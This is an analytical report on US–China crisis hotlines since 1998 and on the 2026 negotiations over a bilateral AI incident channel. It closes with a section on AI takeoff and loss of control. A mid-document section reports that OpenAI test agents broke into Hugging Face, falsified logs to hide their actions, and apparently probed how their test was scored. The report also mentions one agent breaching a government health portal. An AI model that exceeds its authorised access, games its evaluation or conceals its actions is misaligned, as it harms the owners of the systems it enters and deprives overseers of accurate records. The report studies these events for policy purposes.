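Better evidence for testing these explanations would have to come largely from Moscow. American records show in detail how Washington prepared its proposals, but the two longest waits for a foreign government's answer were for Soviet decisions. Records of why the Soviet leaders agreed on 5 April 1963 and again on 10 November 1970 would be more useful than more American memoirs.

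## US–China crisis channels before AI, 1998 to 2025

The American and Chinese governments have set up several crisis channels since 1998. None needed inspectors or a jointly staffed office, and some took only months to agree on. But in 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, American officials tried to reach Chinese leaders during crises and either waited a long time for an answer or got none.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Agreed | Time taken |
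|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Summit of 29 October 1997 | 19 January 1998 | 82 days |
| Leaders' telephone line | Summit of 29 October 1997 | About 30 April 1998 | Six months |
| Defense Telephone Link | American suggestion in 2003 | 29 February 2008 | About five years |
| Memoranda on encounters and on military activities | Xi Jinping's suggestion in June 2013 | November 2014 | 17 months |

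### The leaders' line and the maritime agreement

President Bill Clinton and Chinese President Jiang Zemin committed to the first two arrangements at their Washington summit in 1997. In remarks reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, Clinton promised a presidential hotline and a maritime agreement "to decrease the chances of miscalculation". Talks on the hotline had started after a confrontation over Taiwan in March 1996, when China fired missiles near the island and Clinton sent two naval battle groups. The hotline was set up about two years after that confrontation.

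Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and her Chinese counterpart signed the hotline agreement during her visit to China, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry history of relations. Clinton made the first call on 25 May 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* reported that he and Jiang talked for 40 minutes about India's nuclear tests. Unlike the Moscow–Washington hotline, the US–China line carried speech. The presidents also used it for ordinary business, such as China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

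The maritime agreement did much less than INCSEA. It contained no rules of conduct and no means of making an urgent call. Under the Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), the two militaries would meet once a year for two or three days, set up working groups, and hold special meetings if both wanted them. They could discuss how to avoid accidents at sea but did not have to agree on anything. AMTI's *In Confidence*, an analysis from a Washington research programme on Asian waters, judged that the agreement had achieved little by 2014.

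### The Defense Telephone Link

The United States first suggested a line between the two defence ministries in 2003, according to GPS Daily's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. China Brief's *Establishment of U.S.-China Military Hotline a Growing Possibility* reported in 2007 that China seemed to have accepted the proposal "after years of stalling". According to Patterson (2008), in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, President George W. Bush raised the subject with the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, that September, and officials signed the agreement in Shanghai in February 2008. The Chinese defence ministry said the line would allow instant contact between military leaders, "especially during emergencies", according to Cao (2008), in *Sino-US deal on military hotline inked*. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, made the first call in April 2008, according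 to Baker (2008), in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*.

In September 2015 the two defense ministries agreed on a voluntary procedure for crisis calls. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), a ministry that wants a call should normally give 48 hours' written notice. It should name the caller and the person it wants to reach, give a reason, and offer an alternative time. In a crisis it may skip the notice, and either side may propose a substitute if the right official is unavailable. The other ministry should reply in writing within 24 hours and may refuse the call.

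Both ministries could therefore comply with the text even if an American defence secretary waited a day to learn that nobody would speak to him. The 1963 hotline memorandum did not require anyone to answer either, but it did require prompt delivery of messages to the head of government.

### The memoranda of 2014

On 19 August 2014 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft about 135 miles east of Hainan, the large island off China's south coast. The fighter came within 30 feet and rolled over the American plane. Dutton and Erickson (2015), both scholars at the US Naval War College, report in *When Eagle Meets Dragon* that the encounter led to eight weeks of negotiation, including five week-long meetings. Xi, by then China's president, had suggested such measures to President Barack Obama 14 months before the interception, so the encounter sped up work on an existing idea,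 much as the missile crisis had done for the hotline. A summit in Beijing that November also gave the negotiators a deadline.

China had long opposed an agreement on military encounters because it implied the kind of enmity Washington and Moscow had had, according to a press report reproduced by U.S. Pacific Command. Both governments had since recognised that they would not settle their legal dispute over the sea and did not want an accident to wreck relations.

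The encounters memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), created no new rules. It refers to conventions on collisions at sea and on aviation that both countries had already joined, and to a code for naval encounters that their navies had helped to write. The memorandum applies everywhere, whereas INCSEA covers only the high seas. But the negotiators ran out of time to write the part on encounters between aircraft, the type of encounter that had prompted the talks. They added it in September 2015 in a supplement with the same title.

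In the other memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), the two ministries say they intend to brief each other on new defence policies and invite observers to exercises. Despite the title, neither has to give advance notice of an exercise, as Dutton and Erickson point out. American officials hoped to add notice of ballistic missile launches, which Washington and Moscow had exchanged since 1988. Some Americans shared China's reluctance to disclose. Dutton and Erickson, for example, advised the US Navy to define the activities it reported as narrowly as possible.

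The two governments set up another hotline in 2016, for cybercrime and related issues. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), a review of these channels by two specialists in Chinese foreign policy, gives that date and describes no crisis in which the hotline was used.

### The embassy bombing of 1999

The leaders' line failed its first serious test within a year. On 8 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and ask him to help restrain the crowds that had trapped the American ambassador in the embassy in Beijing. His officials suggested a call, but Beijing did not take up the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). Two days after the bombing, Jiang talked to President Boris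 Yeltsin over the Beijing–Moscow line.

Jiang finally spoke to Clinton on 14 May. By then China had postponed high-level military contacts, and the two militaries did not agree on a programme to resume them until January 2000, according to a report on DVIDS, the US military's news service. Jiang was able to take Yeltsin's call, so his delay in taking Clinton's looks like a choice. But he may have needed time to agree with his colleagues on what to say to Clinton, which a friendly conversation with Yeltsin would not have required.

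Moscow had received the same treatment during border fighting in 1969. Kosygin, the Soviet premier, tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but the Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, laughed when he told Nixon this story in 1972. Zhou said the operator had acted without orders.

### The collision of April 2001

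On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan with an American EP-3, a slow propeller plane that collects electronic signals. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese base on the island, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, tried to reach the Chinese foreign ministry that Sunday morning. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, remembers that the ministry received Prueher at 7 p.m., almost 12 hours after the collision. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026), Prueher himself remembers an urgent call from the ministry at about nine.

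The two men also explain the silence differently. Johnson heard later that Jiang and most senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, and he concluded that the ministry had no round-the-clock operations centre. Prueher says the ministry was not accepting calls, because Chinese officials want "a pretty good game plan together" before they talk to anyone. Both explanations could be right, since officials would have struggled to agree on a plan while their leaders were away.

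Delays continued after the first meeting. The foreign ministry said that American diplomats could see the crew on the second day, but the officer in charge on Hainan refused, and they were not admitted until late on 3 April. Jiang then left for Latin America, and Johnson says the process almost stopped. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, tried to telephone Qian Qichen, a senior official travelling with Jiang, and learned that he was "not available". The talks moved quickly once Jiang returned. Prueher signed a letter saying that the Americans were sorry about the pilot's death and about landing without permission. The crew had requested permission by radio but received no reply.

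Neither Johnson nor Prueher describes any attempt to use the leaders' line. The line might not have helped, because the two governments were arguing about blame and an apology, and neither suspected the other of preparing an attack. But the delay prolonged the crew's detention, and for half a day American officials had to guess how Beijing saw the collision.

### Calls between 2016 and 2025

When a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in 2016, its crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return and then ignored them. Freeman and McFarland say that neither side seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link.

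The clearest success on record for any of these channels came in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officials feared that President Donald Trump might start a military crisis with China before the American election. Unofficial contacts, such as retired officers and scholars, told the Pentagon about this fear. Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland think that China welcomed the call because it saw American military action as a real possibility.

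In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Milley and Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two militaries' regular talks also stopped after the visit. The reason for the unanswered calls is not on record, but the suspension of the talks suggests that China was ignoring the calls in protest at the visit.

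In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States, Austin asked to speak to Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, over the link. Wei refused, and his ministry gave as its reason that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had understood that the link was for this kind of event. But the refusal was consistent with the 2015 procedure if China replied in writing within a day.

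The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. In 2024 Marshall wrote in *Why the US and China's relationship is vital* that progress had been slow. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, met his Chinese counterpart and announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland describe such announcements as a ritual that is unlikely to have much practical effect. They observe that China tends to suspend contacts during a crisis and negotiate new ones afterwards, because it values the negotiations as a way to repair relations. If they are right, a new agreement is a sign that relations are improving but is little evidence that anyone will answer in the next crisis.

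### How the Chinese system slows an answer

American officials well below the top can often talk to foreigners and make decisions during a crisis. Freeman and McFarland explain that in the Chinese system, orders move down more readily than information moves up, and only the highest leaders make such decisions. An official who talked to the Americans on his own initiative could face charges of foreign influence. Officials therefore wait until the leaders have consulted the relevant parts of the Communist Party, the army and the government, which may take days.

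Information can also reach the leaders through an interested party. Mulvenon reports in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that most analysts at the time believed the army controlled what China's leaders learned about the collision, which limited what the foreign ministry could offer. Prueher had prepared for this problem. One of Jiang's aides had warned him that the foreign ministry would not always present his views as he wished, and had named two men close to Jiang who could pass on a message. Prueher had met both men before the collision, and he sent messages through them during the crisis.

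Freeman and McFarland take up an idea from Ruhl, the hotline analyst, for a text link on which a junior officer could confirm receipt of a message without replying to it. The sender would at least know that the message had arrived, and the officer would not risk his career. A text would also give the leaders time to agree on an answer. But the 2016 drone incident shows the limit of this idea, because the Chinese crew acknowledged the American messages but kept the drone.

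Outsiders can't easily tell slow procedures from deliberate silence. The evidence from 2001 fits slow procedures well, since decisions stopped when Jiang travelled and resumed when he came back. The 2023 refusal was deliberate, since the defence ministry defended it in public. Better equipment and a duty officer might shorten delays caused by slow procedures, but would do little if a leader does not want to talk.

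### The Chinese case against safety rules

Zhou Bo, a fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, welcomed the encounters memorandum but set out the main Chinese objection to such rules. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (Zhou 2015), he points out that every really dangerous encounter had taken place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. American ships and aircraft were there to gather intelligence, and he argues that there would be no incidents if they stayed away. He compares the US Navy to an intruder in China's courtyard and asks whether Chinese sailors should keep a safe distance from someone who is harming their country.

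Freeman and McFarland use the phrase "seatbelts for speeders" for the further argument that safety measures encourage the behaviour that makes them necessary. If American pilots know that Chinese pilots will keep their distance and that a telephone call will smooth over any accident, Washington can send more flights at less risk. On this view, danger is one of the few things that might discourage surveillance, and a guarantee that calls will be answered would reduce that danger.

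Silence can also be useful as a signal. Freeman and McFarland cite Chinese writings that treat a crisis as both a danger and an opportunity to show resolve and gain leverage. On that view, Beijing can refuse a call to show Washington how seriously it takes an offence, without weakening its military position. Beijing also sees the American interest in hotlines as a distraction from what it considers the root cause of the trouble, Washington's failure to respect China's political system and core interests.

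The United States replies, partly on legal grounds, that military ships and aircraft may operate freely in any country's economic zone, and that China is welcome to do the same off American coasts. Zhou considers this hypocritical, because China has neither the ability nor the wish to spy on the continental United States in this way. He also notes that American fighters intercepted Russian military planes 55 miles from Alaska in September 2014. But the American complaint is about how Chinese pilots carry out interceptions, and the rules allow interception from a safe distance. Dutton and Erickson add that Chinese forces operated in the American economic zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2013 and 2014, and that American forces responded safely.

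Some evidence suggests that danger does little to discourage surveillance. Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister in 2001, wrote in his memoir that American flights had become more frequent and closer from the second half of 2000. The two countries then had only general rules for encounters. The collision then nearly killed an entire American crew. According to a translation of the memoir, the flights resumed almost as soon as the crew was released. If an accident that bad didn't stop the flights, the lack of safety rules probably wasn't preventing many. The seatbelt argument could still be right about smaller changes in the number or closeness of flights, which can't be measured from these accounts.

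### Why Moscow accepted rules sooner

Moscow agreed to discuss rules for naval encounters in 1970, when its fleet was growing quickly and some of its captains were inexperienced. China was in a similar position in 2014. Zhou expected its expanding navy to meet American ships more often and in more places, and he valued an agreement that put the two militaries on a somewhat equal footing, as INCSEA had done for the Soviet Navy.

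The 2001 collision could have taught Beijing the same lesson about its own pilots. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific at the time, told The Wire China that the collision showed Chinese leaders how "reckless behavior by pretty junior people" could put pressure on the government. Even so, China took another thirteen years to accept a memorandum on encounters, and the memorandum was weaker than INCSEA.

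Geography probably explains part of the difference. Soviet and American ships followed each other across every ocean, so rules protected both navies' surveillance. The dangerous US–China encounters took place near China, where the same rules mainly protect American surveillance. China may benefit more from these rules as its ships spend more time near Hawaii and Guam, although Zhou's article shows that Chinese officers did not yet see the situation as symmetrical.

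Hu Bo of Peking University, cited by Freeman and McFarland, offers another explanation. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military power, and that China, being weaker, cannot safely be as open. According to Patterson, the United States had about 880 missiles that could hit China in 2008, and the Pentagon estimated that China had about 30 that could reach the continental United States. Secrecy helps protect a force that small. But the argument applies better to nuclear weapons than to rules for ships, since the Soviet Navy was also weaker than the American one when the Soviet Union accepted INCSEA.

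The Soviet Navy kept holding INCSEA's yearly reviews through the crises of the early 1980s. The US–China maritime agreement also provides for yearly meetings, but Beijing has suspended military talks when it wanted to protest. As a result, the two militaries have tended to lose regular contact when relations were worst.

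## US–China talks on AI incidents, 2023 to December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By early December neither government had said publicly which incidents count, which offices would run the channel or whether it was working. They had first agreed to talk about AI almost three years earlier, but those talks lapsed when the US administration changed.

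| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Mid-May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to open a new dialogue |
| 20–23 September 2026 | Trade negotiators in New York and Washington | First session of the dialogue |
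| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | AI incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Oral understanding on military decisions, according to Washington |

### Geneva and Lima

The foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, announced the first round of talks in April 2024, according to VOV World, a Vietnamese state broadcaster. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reports that both governments called the Geneva meeting "constructive".

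Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Beijing seems to have treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, much as it had treated talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If Beijing values such talks chiefly as a sign of good relations, it has less reason to continue them when relations worsen.

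In August 2024 Wang met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and the Chinese press release pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). There is no public sign that it took place. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 agreement, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government was known to want to hand to a machine.

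The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in January 2025, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it. The talks had only the officials who attended them, whereas the hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which outlasted many presidents, had equipment, permanent staff and messages to exchange every day.

### From Beijing to New York

Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American media reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China repeated these reports but noted that no official had confirmed them.

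Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after the summit that the two countries would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed this on 19 May, according to Malay Mail (2026) and the state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that the two governments' shared worry at that point was misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. Guo's statement did not mention a channel for incidents.

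But the idea was already circulating in China. By late June the newsletter aisafetychina had summarised the views of a Chinese scholar who thought a sweeping framework was unrealistic and wanted narrow steps, including "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". She warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The Americans had made almost the same argument for the hotline in their December 1962 paper.

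The two governments gave the subject to their trade negotiators. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led talks that began on 20 September. Bessent called them "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)), and the Chinese account called them candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

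*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that at these talks the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Four days later the ministry said that Bessent and He would set up the dialogue within the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

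An advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He meet regularly and can speak for their presidents. But it also exposes the AI talks to tariff disputes. If either government walks out of the trade consultations, it will probably leave the AI dialogue too. Trade negotiators also don't normally run offices that can answer a warning at any hour, so other officials will have to operate the channel.

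### Two announcements

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. But shortly before midnight in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

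Xinhua published the Chinese version about ten hours later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council, the central government, published the same wording on AI. The American wording in the table comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

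| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |

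Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but China kept using "AI".

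The difference in terms does little harm as long as both governments mean the whole field of AI. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any person. Under that definition, an accident with one of today's AI systems would not be an SI incident. A signed text would need to define the two terms as equivalent.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which supports the commerce ministry's claim that a first session had already taken place. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, describes the November talks as the first.

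The two governments disagreed more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an important pathway to global governance of AI, in which China wants the United Nations to have the central role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An incident channel suited both positions because it carries messages and sets no rules for AI developers.

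The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This separate project continues the series of military arrangements that began in 1998.

### Whether the July break-in caused the agreement

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, often by operating a computer.) According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

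The White House announced the channel 74 days after the break-in ended, but the break-in may not have been the cause. The presidents had agreed to a dialogue two months before the break-in, unexpected AI behaviour was reportedly already on their agenda, and the Chinese scholar had suggested an incident mechanism by June.

The break-in may still have changed the focus of the dialogue. In May the reported common concern was terrorists and criminals. In September Bessent spoke of responding to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, and his government had a specific proposal for alerts. Pressure for tighter regulation had also grown, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had urged the two countries to talk.

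Officials gave broader reasons for the agreement. While the two governments were discussing alerts, Bessent stressed the need for transparency between the two leading AI powers, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). In November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither man mentioned Hugging Face in these reported statements. There could still be a connection, because Bessent had little reason to remind a Chinese audience that an American company had lost control of its agents.

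The summit may also have been a cause. It gave the negotiators a deadline, and because the visit produced no major breakthroughs, both governments had reason to want something to announce. The incident channel gave them that without requiring concessions on chips or tariffs.

On this evidence, the break-in probably sharpened and sped up an existing idea, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline. But the missile crisis frightened both governments, whereas the July break-in was an attack by American agents on an American company, with no reported Chinese victims. The date of the first American draft of the alert proposal would help to settle whether the idea came first, because the break-in cannot have been the proposal's origin if officials wrote that draft before 11 July.

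### What the channel lacks

The agreement does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA had different expectations of what would trigger its use.

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical damage or cause heavy economic losses. His example was a hospital that has to stop working because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected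 behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

These descriptions would cover very different events. The July break-in would meet Triolo's condition but perhaps not Chan's, since the reports describe an intrusion and concealment rather than serious damage. A model that escaped its developer's control inside the company's own network would meet neither condition, but it would count as an accident during research. The other government may most want to hear about this last case, which it is also least able to detect.

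Triolo's trigger requires less judgement, because investigators can establish whether an agent entered a system without permission. Chan's would spare both governments a stream of minor reports, but someone would have to decide how much harm is serious. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 had the same problem, because someone had to judge whether an accident "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". Washington and Moscow also set few fixed triggers for cyber notifications, and their risk reduction centers have carried very few of them.

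No office in either country has publicly taken charge of the channel. Triolo said it would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. That would be hard in Beijing, where officials have often been slow to answer American calls. The 1963 hotline memorandum dealt with both staffing and the delivery of messages.

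There is also no known rule requiring companies to report incidents to their governments for use in the channel. Triolo thinks both governments would need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. An AI accident will probably happen in a private company, and the government may learn of it from the newspapers, whereas its own officers are likely to hear of an accident with one of its nuclear weapons.

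Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report from August, the company found on 20 July, four days later, that its agents had probably carried it out. A similar delay could occur if the target were a Chinese company.

1. The Chinese company notices the intrusion and tells its government, perhaps within a day or two. The traffic appears to come from the United States.
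2. Beijing asks Washington over the channel whether it knows about the attack. Washington honestly answers no, because the American developer has not yet connected the attack with its own test.
3. A week after the attack ends, the developer discovers the connection. If no rule requires it to report, its lawyers may advise waiting.
4. Washington finally explains that the agents came from a test and that nobody ordered the attack. Beijing must decide whether to believe an explanation that contradicts the first answer.

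The channel would be useful in step 2 even with no explanation to give, because a prompt and honest "we are looking into it" is better than silence. But a faster line would not shorten step 3, while a reporting duty would. METR, a research organisation that investigated the July break-in, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. A Chinese investigator who saw only the attack could hardly have guessed that.

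An honest report may also reveal what a company's unreleased model can do, how the company tests it and where its security failed. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Some Chinese experts favour mandatory reporting of AI incidents within China. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. He and other speakers opposed American calls to slow AI development but supported working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. They were not speaking for the Chinese government.

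Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the two governments could go much further than they had in September. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give up an advantage. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. His argument applies more to limits on AI development than to naming an office or agreeing on a trigger, which would not set either country back in AI.

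### Chip controls and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The White House had said the same more than six weeks earlier, so his words suggest that the channel had not yet been set up.

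On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies can rent the computing power of chips they cannot buy. China has broken off military talks in the past to protest against American actions, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China was hosting the summit and wanted to keep a trade truce that was due to expire in January, so its decision to go ahead with the meeting may have had little to do with AI.

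The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a narrower category than "any military decisions". AsiaOne published the Reuters report of his remarks as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

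No written statement from the meeting contains this understanding, according to VOA. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said both countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. That article also raises the question of what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might approve each strike, or approve a whole operation and leave the strikes to a machine. Neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

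The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments endorsed the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, while the only evidence for the wider promise is one American official's description of a private conversation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that wartime commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions are reserved for people.

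BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. It gives no terms, and Bessent did not use the phrase in the remarks Reuters reported. Trump told the APEC meeting that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it".

### The position in early December

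Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November, and specialists expected it around the Shenzhen summit. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the realistic aim was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

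By 4 December, no one had publicly confirmed that the round had taken place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials may count that as the promised exchange, or they may have met privately. But in September China's commerce ministry had announced the first session within days, so its silence this time is some evidence that no formal session took place. There was also no public sign that the incident channel had opened or carried a message.

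By 4 December 2026, 70 days had passed since the White House announced the AI incident channel. The 1963 hotline took 76 days from Soviet acceptance to signature, so the channel was not yet late by that standard. But in 1963 named negotiators were known to be working on a text within days, and nothing similar was public in 2026.

The next opportunity was the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump was expected to meet Xi there for the fourth time since May, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says Putin unlikely to attend Florida G20*. In September both leaders had said they intended to attend each other's summits. On 4 December, however, Trump said only that China would be represented, without saying at what level, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*

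Tariffs were likely to take up much of any meeting, because the presidents had left Shenzhen without settling the planned cuts or the future of the truce. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the unfinished tariff deal and the new chip controls as tests of the improved relations. Neither government had announced an AI agreement for Miami. The United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on the incident channel would have to come from the two presidents or their trade negotiators.

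## Whether such agreements could form during an AI takeoff

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up their own development and their capabilities rise far faster than before. If one began, Washington and Beijing might not have time to set up a working channel. Even if they did, the channel might do nothing about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The hotline's dates are evidence about the first problem but not the second.

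### How long a takeoff might last

A takeoff would begin when AI systems took over much of AI research. Better systems would do the research faster, which would produce better systems sooner. If research ran at ten times its usual pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks. Forecasters disagree about how long this feedback could continue before a shortage of computing power or the time needed for experiments limited it.

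The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* gave a median estimate of about one year, with wide margins, between the first AI system that could match the best human programmers in AI research and the first that was far better than people at every intellectual task. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need for each step, then shortened those times to account for AI speeding up the work. The estimate depends heavily on the size of those speed-ups, and nobody has yet observed any as large as the later steps require.

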